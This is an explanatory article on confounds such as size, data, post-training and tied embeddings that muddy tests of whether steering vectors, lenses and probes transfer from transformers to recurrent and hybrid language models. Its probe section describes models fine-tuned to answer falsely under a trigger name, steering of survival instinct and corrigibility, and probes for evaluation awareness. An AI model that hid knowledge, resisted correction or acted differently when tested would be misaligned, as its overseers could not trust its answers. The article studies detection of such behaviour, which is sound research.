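# Confounds in Testing Whether Alignment Techniques Transfer to Non-Transformer Models

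## What does it mean for an alignment technique to transfer to a new architecture?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Alignment techniques are methods for making a model behave as its developers and users intend, and interpretability techniques are methods for finding out what happens inside it. Researchers developed most techniques of both kinds on one architecture, the transformer. A network's architecture is the structure of its computation, as distinct from its size, training data and training procedure.

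Since late 2023, other architectures have become good enough to compete with transformers, and several of the most popular downloadable models of 2026 are no longer pure transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early test of whether alignment techniques developed on transformers still work on other architectures. This is hard to test because two models with different architectures usually differ in many other ways, and any of those differences can make a sound technique appear to fail.

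### How information moves between tokens

Transformers and recurrent models have the same overall layout. Both hold one vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, at every token position, and each layer in a stack updates these vectors in turn. Part of each layer processes each position separately. The architectures differ in the component that carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

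In a transformer that component is attention. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough from the makers of a program for running large models, gives the arithmetic. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, and it stores the key and value of every token so far. At token t it then does the following:

1. It scores each token up to and including t by taking the dot product of t's query with that token's key and dividing by the square root of the key's dimension.
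2. It exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, which gives weights that sum to one.
3. It multiplies each stored value by its weight and adds up the results.

In "The cat slept because it was tired", attention at "it" can put nearly all its weight on "cat", no matter how far back "cat" is. But this requires comparing every new token with all the earlier ones, so a text of N tokens takes about N²/2 dot products, and the stored keys and values keep growing as the text gets longer.

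A recurrent layer has no such store. It has a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that it updates at each token. In linear attention, the simplest modern form, the state is a matrix S. Each token adds the product of its key and value, k vᵀ, and a query q reads out Sᵀq. S has no separate slot for each token, and this matters. Suppose a text says that a man lives in Beijing and, many pages later, that he has moved to Shanghai. Both facts go in under much the same key, so a later query returns a blend of the two cities. A refinement called DeltaNet first reads out r, the value that S already returns for the current key, and then writes only the correction:

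S_new = S_old + β k (v − r)ᵀ

For keys of length one, β = 1 fully replaces Beijing with Shanghai and β = 0 changes nothing. Gated DeltaNet, the version used in many current models, also shrinks the old state by some factor at every token, so older material fades.

Some mixing remains under any update rule. If the angle between two keys is θ, reading one also returns cos θ times the value stored under the other, and a 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 directions that are all at right angles to one another. Mamba and RWKV, two older recurrent families, also have a fixed-size memory but implement it differently. Mamba combines a short convolution over neighbouring tokens with a state-space model whose parameters depend on the input. RWKV alternates a form of linear attention with a block that serves roughly the same function as the transformer's position-wise feed-forward layer.

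Recurrent layers use much less memory than attention layers on long texts. For a text of 32,000 tokens, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one standard attention layer at 512 MiB and one Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, at 1.05 MiB. But recurrent models struggle to copy passages and to recall particular earlier tokens. Transformers are weak at state tracking, which means following something through a long series of updates.

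### Hybrids, and what all these models share

A hybrid model mixes the two kinds of layer, so that most layers need little compute and a few can still look up individual tokens. The proportions vary between models. The layer counts below come from Raschka's *hybrid attention*, except those for Kimi K3, which come from SGLang. Kimi Delta Attention is a variant of Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 is a successor to Mamba.

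| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 |

A finding about one hybrid model may be weak evidence about another, because hybrids combine recurrent and attention layers in different ratios. Nemotron 3 Super has five recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Qwen3.5 has three.

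All these models learn in the same way at first, by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. Nearly all of them also have a residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. If h is that vector and F is whatever a layer computes, then

h(next layer) = h + F(h)

whether F contains attention or a recurrent state. Most interpretability techniques act on h, so on a recurrent model they at least have somewhere to act. Paulo and colleagues argue that one of the methods they tested depends, conceptually, on this additive structure and on nothing else in the transformer. There is a reason for doubt too. What an attention layer can draw on sits in the keys and values of identifiable earlier tokens. What a recurrent layer can draw on sits compressed in a state that most techniques never touch.

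### The techniques

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to change its behaviour. To find one, they commonly run the model on pairs of prompts, one with an answer that shows the behaviour, such as flattery, and one with an answer that does not. They subtract the mean activations of the second group from those of the first, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add the result to the residual stream while the model generates text.

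A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. One use is to recover the correct answer to a question when the model has been trained to give a wrong one.

Lenses decode a model's intermediate layers into predictions. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first applies a small linear correction, fitted separately for each layer to bring the decoded prediction close to the model's final one.

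A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept, which they can then look for or switch off.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the model's weights instead of reading or editing its activations. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

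These methods rely on different properties of the model. DPO needs only the probabilities of whole answers, which any language model supplies, so architecture can affect it only by changing how the model learns. The logit lens relies on the residual stream midway through the model already being in roughly the form the output step needs.

### Measuring transfer

Let m be a score for whatever the technique should improve. The effect of the technique on architecture a is

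D(a) = m(a, with) − m(a, without)

and the transfer gap is

D(transformer) − D(new architecture).

A gap near zero means the technique works about as well on both architectures. When people say a technique failed to transfer, they usually mean that the gap is large and positive.

The subtraction in D matters because final scores alone can mislead in either direction. For example, a hypothetical technique might be meant to make models refuse harmful requests, with each model scored by the percentage of those requests it refuses.

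| Invented model | Without | With | Effect D | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55 | 85 | 30 | |
| Recurrent model A | 30 | 62 | 32 | −2 |
| Recurrent model B | 80 | 84 | 4 | 26 |

Final scores alone are a misleading measure of transfer. The technique improved model A slightly more than it improved the transformer, but A finished at 62 against the transformer's 85 because it started lower. Model B finished at 84, though the technique hardly changed its score. Model B also shows a weakness in the formula, since it had only 20 points left to gain and even a perfect technique would have left a transfer gap of 10. Reports of a transfer gap should therefore include the starting scores.

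Taking differences removes the head start of one model over another. It does not remove differences in how strongly the models respond. Write c for everything about the transformer and its test apart from architecture, and c′ for the same things on the recurrent side. Then

D(transformer, c) − D(recurrent, c′) = [D(transformer, c) − D(recurrent, c)] + [D(recurrent, c) − D(recurrent, c′)].

The first bracket is the effect of architecture and the second is the effect of everything else. Say the technique gains 30 points on the transformer and 10 on the recurrent model, a gap of 20. If the same recurrent design, with the transformer's data, size and care in tuning, would have gained 26, then architecture accounts for 4 of those 20 points. The trouble is that the 26 belongs to a model that usually does not exist. Somebody would have to train it, and the result would be a matched pair, two models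 as alike as possible except in architecture. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid come fairly close to that. (The split is not unique, either. Giving the transformer the recurrent model's conditions may yield a different figure, since size or data can matter more for one design than for the other.)

### The confounds

A confound is a difference between the compared models, other than architecture, that could produce the observed transfer gap. Where it does so and researchers blame the architecture, the result is a false failure. A confound can also push the other way and hide a real failure, for instance when the recurrent model happens to have had the better post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The ones that matter most here are:

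- Size. If a technique works better on larger models, a small recurrent model will do worse than a large transformer whatever its layers contain.
- Training data. A probe cannot read out a distinction that the model never learned.
- Post-training. A steering vector for refusal has little to amplify in a model that nobody trained to refuse.
- Settings. The usual steering strengths, layers and learning rates come from experience with transformers, and a new architecture may need others.
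- Place of application. A researcher may edit the residual stream when the relevant information sits in the recurrent state.
- Software. Code for recurrent layers is younger, and a bug or a rounding error lowers scores just as a failed technique would.
- Chance. Two training runs of one architecture that differ only in their random seed will also show a gap of some size.

The same problem occurs outside alignment. Ling 2.5, a hybrid with roughly a trillion parameters, generates text about 3.5 times as fast as the similarly large Kimi K2 at a length of 32,000 tokens, according to its developers. Raschka points out that this compares two complete systems and does not isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. Alignment tests face a further difficulty, because a tendency to flatter or deceive is harder to measure than speed.

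### Hybrids in wide use

Whether alignment techniques transfer to new architectures was not an urgent question at first. According to *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post by an Olmo developer in the Interconnects newsletter, the first wave of such models in 2023 did not last, partly because the software was awkward to use and partly because quality dropped at larger scale. Then *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reported a hybrid that beat full attention in like-for-like comparisons, and by early 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4 were hybrids too.

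Hybrids came close to the front of the field in the second half of 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. In October it announced on its Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro was a post-trained version of K3, so the newer model keeps the hybrid design. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the open release in November. On launch day, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 in independent testing by Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, became the most-liked model on the sharing site Hugging Face in September, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). It also combines Gated DeltaNet with standard attention, as alokrm (2026) explains in *Deploying Qwen3.8-27B*. The newest hybrids are research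 models from the Allen Institute for AI, which Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented on 30 November. They have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and four of every five layers are recurrent. Outsiders do not know what architectures the closed models use. The Interconnects post estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of the three leading closed models is recurrent, and calls this a total guess.

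Developers already have to decide whether to rely on alignment techniques developed for transformers in widely used hybrid models. A misleading test result could lead them to drop a safeguard that works or trust one that is useless.

The newest designs also change the residual stream, the feature that made transfer plausible. According to SGLang, Kimi K3 replaces the single running sum with Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of the original token vector, summaries of earlier blocks of layers and the partial sum of its own block. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the coming Qwen4 architecture, widens the residual stream to four lanes with gates for reading and writing, according to an August 2026 summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. If a lens or a steering vector fails on one of these models, the cause may be the recurrent layers or the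 altered residual stream, and a comparison with an ordinary transformer would not show which.

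## What did the first direct test find, and what could it not separate?

In 2024, three researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, repeated three published transformer experiments on recurrent models from the Mamba and RWKV families. They tested steering vectors, the tuned lens, and probes on models trained to give false answers. They left out the hybrid model StripedHyena 7B because it contains attention. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this work, concluded that the techniques largely work on recurrent models without modification.

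Some of the models they compared were much better matched than others.

| Test | Recurrent | Transformer | In common | Main known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B | Rough size, pretraining corpus, chat dataset | Developers and training recipe |
| Steering | RWKV-5 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Rough size | Pretraining data and post-training |
| Tuned lens | Mamba 1.4B, RWKV 1.5B | Pythia 1.4B | Rough size, pretraining corpus | Mamba's tied embeddings |
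| Probes | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B | Rough size, pretraining corpus, fine-tuning tasks | Developers and training recipe |

The researchers added BTLM to the study because it was trained on SlimPajama, the text corpus also used to train their Mamba model. They describe only that pair as a one-to-one comparison for steering.

### Steering

The steering test reused multiple-choice questions from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The questions cover seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct and corrigibility (accepting correction from humans). Each question has two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues computed each steering vector from the activations at the answer letter, applied it with multipliers usually between −3 and 3, and measured how much the probability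 of the answer showing the behaviour changed. To get chat models, they fine-tuned Mamba, BTLM and RWKV on OpenHermes 2.5, a public chat dataset, whereas Llama 2 7B Chat already had its developer's post-training.

Steering changed Mamba's answer probabilities by at most 0.15 and BTLM's by at most 0.2, with little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in these smaller models. Among the 7B models, RWKV shifted less than Llama on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. RWKV also responded more steadily than Llama, where a bigger multiplier did not always produce a bigger shift.

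Mamba's maximum came on survival instinct and BTLM's on hallucination, so subtracting 0.15 from 0.2 compares two different behaviours, and the resulting 0.05 is not a usable transfer gap. Measuring one would require testing the same behaviour in both models.

The weak sycophancy result is poor evidence about recurrence, because the technique was already unreliable for sycophancy on Llama 2 7B Chat, the transformer for which Panickssery and colleagues developed it. Without steering, they measured an average probability of 0.69 for the sycophantic answer. A multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.54, as intended, but a multiplier of +1, which should have raised it, lowered it to 0.62.

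Refusal is a more serious case because steering had a strong effect on a transformer. On Llama 2 7B Chat, going from −1 to +1 raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.42 to 0.89. But Llama had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback for safety, while RWKV had been fine-tuned only on OpenHermes. BTLM, a transformer with the same chat dataset as RWKV, offers a partial check, and steering hardly changed its refusals either. Weak refusal steering is therefore associated with the chat data at least as closely as with the architecture.

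Size could also explain BTLM's weak response, since it is less than half the size of Llama 2 7B. Panickssery and colleagues also found that vectors computed on the Llama 2 base model, before any chat training, steer the chat version, which suggests that safety training does not create the whole effect. Steering a Llama 2 base model fine-tuned on OpenHermes would have removed the difference in post-training.

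#### The same multiplier can be a different dose

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αr, where r is the steering vector and α the multiplier. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length. Paulo and colleagues chose not to, because activations differ in size from model to model and vectors of equal length do not have equal effects.

Their choice handles a pure difference in scale. If every activation in one model is five times as large as in another, r is five times as large too, and α = 1 pushes both models by the same proportion. But that proportion is α|r|/|h|, and |r|/|h| can differ for other reasons. One model may separate the two kinds of answer less widely, or a few very large components unrelated to the behaviour may inflate |h|. Suppose |h| is 30 in both models and |r| is 3 in one and 1 in the other. A multiplier of 2 is then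 a 20% push in the first model and a 7% push in the second. If the second model responds less, the smaller push may be the reason.

The result of steering also depends on how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a vector does not account for this. Two models steered with the same multiplier can therefore end up showing different amounts of the behaviour.

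#### Reporting the best layer

For each multiplier, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest result, meaning the highest probability of the behaviour for positive multipliers and the lowest for negative ones. This protects against concluding that steering fails in Mamba when it was only applied at the wrong layer. Panickssery and colleagues had steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 for every behaviour, and there is no reason to expect layer 13 to be the right one in Mamba.

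Picking the best of many layers inflates the measured effect, because the layer with the largest shift is partly selected by chance. If steering did nothing at any layer, and each measured shift had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the largest of 32 independent measurements would still average about 0.06, and the largest of 64 about 0.07. The real inflation is smaller because every layer is tested on the same questions, so their errors overlap. The rule inflates the results for both models, so it distorts the gap between them less than it distorts the size of each effect. But it may account for much of the shift in behaviours that barely moved.

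The rule also hides reversals, because the summary never includes a layer where a positive multiplier made the behaviour less likely. The points on a curve across multipliers may also come from different layers.

#### Steering through the recurrent state

The researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers because their memory is small and compressed, but ordinary steering gave no sign that they were. They also computed the same kind of difference from the recurrent state and added it there, which is possible only in recurrent models. This too changed behaviour in Mamba and RWKV. In one demonstration, they subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half the difference to RWKV's state just before its reply. The model then wrote a story in French.

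Using both methods together worked slightly better than using one, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that changing the residual stream already changes what the layers write into the state.

The steering test shows that an unmodified transformer method can shift several behaviours in two recurrent families. Later work on the Mamba family also supports the general idea of editing activations. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports that multiplying selected activations by a constant improved performance by an average of 8.27% across five models and six benchmarks, though this gain is in task performance, not refusal or sycophancy. The smaller effects on recurrent models are not yet evidence that recurrence weakens steering.

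### The tuned lens and tied embeddings

For the lens test, the researchers followed *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) as closely as they could. They trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-4, and compared the results with those for Pythia, a family of transformers. All the models were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, so training data was not a major confound.

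The tuned lens worked on both kinds of model. At every layer it predicted the text better than the logit lens did, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. But the logit lens did far worse on Mamba's early layers than on RWKV's, and even the tuned lens mostly returned the token Mamba had just read. In the appendix to the 2024 preprint, Mamba's tuned lens also trails RWKV's at the same relative depth in every size tested.

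Mamba's embeddings probably explain much of this. A language model uses a vector e to represent each input token and a vector u to score each possible next token. Many models learn these two sets of vectors separately, but Mamba's embeddings are tied, meaning that it uses one set for both purposes, so u = e.

Now apply the logit lens before any layer has added anything. The residual stream holds only e(x), the vector of the current token x. Leaving aside normalisation, the lens gives each candidate v the score

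e(v) · e(x) = |e(v)| |e(x)| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when v is x itself, so x usually gets the top score. After "The cat sat on the", the lens predicts another "the". English rarely repeats a word immediately, and a confident mistake costs more than a blind guess. Spreading probability evenly over 50,000 tokens costs about 15.6 bits per token, while giving the correct token a chance of one in a million costs about 20.

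This derivation doesn't depend on how a model moves information between positions, so the same thing should happen in transformers. Belrose and colleagues found that it does in BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. Tying alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-2 also has tied embeddings and the logit lens works reasonably well on it.

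The tuned lens learns an adjustment for each layer, so it could in principle correct the echo. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, show why a penalty remains. They compared tied and untied versions of the transformer OLMo-1B, measuring the distance between the tuned lens's prediction at the input layer and the model's final prediction. It was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one, and the difference narrowed in later layers. The two versions were trained on different editions of their corpus, which could account for some of the difference. But the distance was also larger in GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, than in Pythia-2.8B, which is untied, and both of those transformers were trained on the Pile.

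Early in training, the signal from the output side dominates the shared vectors. By the end of training, the tied OLMo's vectors resemble the untied model's output vectors (average cosine similarity 0.72 after a linear alignment) more than its input vectors (0.53). The first layers therefore start from vectors better suited to predicting output tokens than to representing input tokens. When Lopardo and colleagues strengthened the input-side signal during training, this bias toward the output side shrank.

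A penalty like Mamba's thus appears between two transformers, neither of which has recurrent layers. We don't know whether recurrence adds a penalty of its own, and the obvious test would be to train an untied Mamba on the Pile. The main result still holds because the tuned lens worked on Mamba despite the penalty.

### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

The last test comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned transformers to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a false rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so Bob accepts 12 + 13 = 35 instead of 25. They trained a probe only on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. If the probe still picks out the true statements,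 the model's activations contain the right answer even when its output is wrong.

Paulo and colleagues repeated this on Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B with eleven tasks. They also tested whether an anomaly detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The detector learns the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flags examples that lie far from it. They report AUROC, which for a probe is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

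| Method | Probe, Mamba | Probe, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

(Difference in means uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. A contrast pair is the same question with "true" appended in one copy and "false" in the other.)

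This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, and its method for choosing a layer is also sounder than the steering test's. It uses Mallen and colleagues' rule, which selects the earliest layer whose probe reaches 95% of the best above-chance score on the kind of question the probe was trained on, so the choice doesn't depend on the test score.

Even so, the small differences mean little. In the preprint's appendix, the per-task scores for difference in means put Mamba ahead on six tasks and behind on five. Nearly all of its average lead comes from SciQ, a set of science questions, where it scored 0.91 against BTLM's 0.67. Without SciQ, the averages are 0.77 and 0.76. The fine-tuned Mamba's own answers as Bob were also closer to the truth on SciQ (0.89 against 0.78), which may have made probing easier.

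A fairer measure is the share of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's that the probe recovers. Mallen and colleagues used a version of this. When each model's own scores as Bob and as Alice define the gap, the appendix figures imply that the probe recovers 76% of it for Mamba and 70% for BTLM. Without SciQ, the shares are 78% for Mamba and 80% for BTLM, which puts BTLM ahead.

The averages also include tasks that could not test the idea. On city capitals, logical inference and modular addition, Mamba's answers were just as accurate for Bob as for Alice, so a probe that copied the model's output would have done equally well with either name in the prompt.

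In the original study, Mallen and colleagues averaged 0.93 on anomaly detection with difference in means across eight transformers. BTLM, also a transformer, reached only 0.85. That drop of 0.08 is more than twice the 0.03 difference between BTLM and Mamba, so something other than recurrence can change this score by more than the supposed transfer gap. Incomplete fine-tuning may be one cause. On the squaring task, the original detector was essentially perfect and BTLM's scored 0.59, but BTLM had apparently not learned Bob's false rule for squaring well, which left the detector little to detect.

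Fine-tuning may also have differed between the paired models. Both received LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Mallen and colleagues had attached these matrices to the attention and feed-forward parts of their transformers, but Mamba has neither. This matters because the fine-tuning method affected results in the original study, where the share recovered by difference in means fell from 68% with LoRA to 57% when the researchers trained all the weights.

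None of this undermines the basic finding that probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered true answers from Mamba about as well as from a transformer of similar size trained on similar data. The evidence does not support ranking one architecture above the other.

### The preprint and the AAAI version

Paulo and colleagues published the paper in the AI alignment track of the AAAI conference on 11 April 2025. Its title differs slightly from the preprint's, but it reports the same experiments with no new models or controls, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence. The AAAI version adds an explicit definition of the recurrent states used for steering and a note on contributions. Paulo ran the Mamba experiments and trained all the lenses, and Marshall ran the RWKV experiments, so differences between the two recurrent families could partly reflect differences in how the two people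 implemented them.

The AAAI version omits the appendices, which contain the layer-by-layer steering results and the scores for each task. Comparing those scores with the summary table shows two apparent errors in both versions. For linear discriminant analysis, Mamba's anomaly scores average 0.79, but the table lists 0.82. For logistic regression on contrast pairs, BTLM's eleven probe scores average 0.71, but the table lists 0.52. BTLM's score on the final task, squaring, is also 0.52, so someone may have copied the wrong column. With the corrected average, Mamba's lead on that method shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05, and its largest lead on any method is 0.07, for plain logistic regression.

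## Can a difference in size pass for a difference in architecture?

It can, in two ways. A small model may lack the behaviour that a technique acts on. A technique can also become stronger or weaker as models grow, even within one architecture.

### Models too weak to test

A model may start with a low score because it has an ability but uses it badly, which leaves a technique plenty of room to help. It may also lack the ability, in which case its score will stay near zero however good the technique is. Researchers call this a floor effect.

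Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, ran into one when applying the logit lens to Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B. Billa used prompts with one-token answers and recorded how often the lens's top prediction was correct at the best layer. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the lens scored 77% on Mamba, the same as the model's own final answers. For simple sums it scored 0% on both recurrent models, against 69% on the transformer Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who tested only sums would have concluded that the lens fails on recurrent models. But both models also got 0% of the sums right in their own output, so the lens had no correct answers to find. (An exact zero may have a duller cause. On the transformer Mistral, Billa had to correct the code that matched digits to tokens, and a similar fault would produce the same zero here.)

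Probes can also score near chance on small models, even when every model is a transformer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a list of six pairs, each linking a name to a task, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the names. They trained a probe to read the right task from a middle layer. Guessing among the six listed tasks would score 0.17. At the end of pretraining, the probes scored close to that on the 160M and 410M models, and between 0.65 and 0.71 on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. A 130M recurrent model could therefore trail Pythia-1B by about 0.5 on this test even if recurrence had no effect. Accuracy rose sharply between 410M and 1B but barely changed between 1B and 6.9B, so keeping model sizes within a factor of three, for example, would not make a comparison safe.

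### Size effects within one architecture

Once a model has the behaviour, greater size may make steering harder. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and found that the largest effect on refusal shrank with size. They fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak change in the probability of the target answer. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. On these numbers, a 13B recurrent model that responded exactly like a 13B transformer would still show a transfer gap of 0.12 against Llama 2 7B. The curve itself deserves little trust. It has three free constants and three data points, and below about 2.3 billion parameters it predicts changes in probability greater than 1.

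*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in another model family, OLMo 2. It used four steering methods to push the models towards four faults, including sycophancy and hallucination. Steering consistently worked better on the 7B model than on the 32B model.

The Pythia models show the opposite trend. Billa steered five of them towards 23 simple concepts, and the average shift in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 at 160M to 0.037 at 6.9B. But the rise was uneven, with a shift of 0.038 at 410M and 0.022 at 1B, so most of the apparent growth comes from the small shift at 160M. This may also reconcile the three studies, since scaling up from 160M mostly adds abilities that a steering vector can act on, whereas a 7B model already has many of them.

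Studies of probes disagree about the effect of model size, even when they use the same test questions. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models for whether a prompt came from a safety test or ordinary use, and reported that the signal grows with size as a power law. They left out the Qwen family, whose results did not fit. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, sampled more sizes within each family and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3B, dropped to 0.690 at 7B and partly recovered at 14B. For probes that detect false statements, however, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports better generalisation in larger Llama 2 models.

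The drop of 0.17 within Gemma 2 is more than twice the largest difference between Mamba and BTLM on any of Paulo and colleagues' probes, once the apparent table error is corrected. Manek also found that the best layer was about 96% of the way through Qwen's 1.5B and 3B models, but within the first 4% of the 14B and 32B models. Probing two models at the same relative depth can therefore favour one purely because of its size.

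The direction of the size effect depends on the technique, the behaviour and the model family, so researchers cannot correct for it with a standard formula. They have to match the models in size or measure the effect directly.

### What counts as the same size?

Models that match on one measure of size usually differ on another. Parameter counts already cause trouble, because they include the tables of token embeddings. Mamba's embeddings are tied, so Mamba-130M has one table where Pythia-160M has two. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, point to this as the reason for Pythia's larger total. With about 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 768, each table takes up some 38 million parameters. Subtracting the tables gives a rough count of what remains for the layers:

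| | Mamba-130M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Vector length | 768 | 768 | 512 |
| Embedding tables | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Parameters outside the tables | 92 million | 83 million | 19 million |

By this count Mamba-130M is slightly larger than Pythia-160M.

The layers don't match one to one either. A Mamba block moves information between tokens and processes each position, but it has about half as many parameters as a Pythia layer, so a Mamba model needs about twice as many blocks to reach the same size. Wang and colleagues found that a feature in Pythia's layer l usually has its closest match near Mamba's layer 2l. Comparing layer 6 in both models would therefore compare the middle of Pythia with a point a quarter of the way through Mamba.

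Merrill and colleagues instead gave their models the same number of layers, number of heads and vector length. But Gated DeltaNet layers have more parameters than attention layers of the same shape, so the hybrid labelled 760M has 948 million parameters. The researchers therefore also compared the models by training compute.

Matching on training tokens conflicts with matching on loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Merrill and colleagues described the loss of each architecture with

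L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If the other terms were equal, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Two such models trained on the same amount of text will differ in loss, and two with the same loss will have seen very different amounts of text.

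The amount of training affects how well alignment techniques work, even when the model's size stays the same. When Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B towards the answer chosen by their probe, they corrected 1.9% of its errors early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end.

Equal compute does not guarantee equal ability either. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, and the transformer Olmo 3 both have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In Merrill and colleagues' evaluations, Falcon Mamba scored 80.9 and Olmo 3 scored 68.8 on Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts, Falcon Mamba scored 23.8 and Olmo 3 scored 84.1 at 16,000 tokens. Differences in training data may explain part of this, but a researcher could call either model stronger depending on the benchmark chosen.

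The right criterion for matching models depends on the question. Someone choosing an architecture on a fixed budget should match compute. Someone asking whether a technique depends on attention should match the models on the behaviour the technique acts on, which removes floor effects. But if a recurrent model must be larger to show the behaviour equally well, matching on behaviour reintroduces a difference in size.

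### Mamba-130M against Pythia-70M

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj et al., 2026) shows how these problems can combine. It compares sparse-autoencoder features from Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M and describes the two models as comparable in parameter scale, but Mamba-130M has four times as many layers and, by the count above, nearly five times as many parameters in its layers.

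The researchers took activations from the middle of each model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and noted which tokens activated each feature. They measured the overlap between a Mamba feature and a Pythia feature by their Jaccard similarity:

J = (tokens that activate both) / (tokens that activate at least one)

For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they kept the highest J with any of Pythia's 32,768 features. These scores all lay between 0.234 and 0.411. They labelled Mamba features scoring above 0.35 "aligned", which covered 99.98% of the Mamba features, and concluded that transformer methods such as steering and circuit analysis are likely to transfer with high fidelity.

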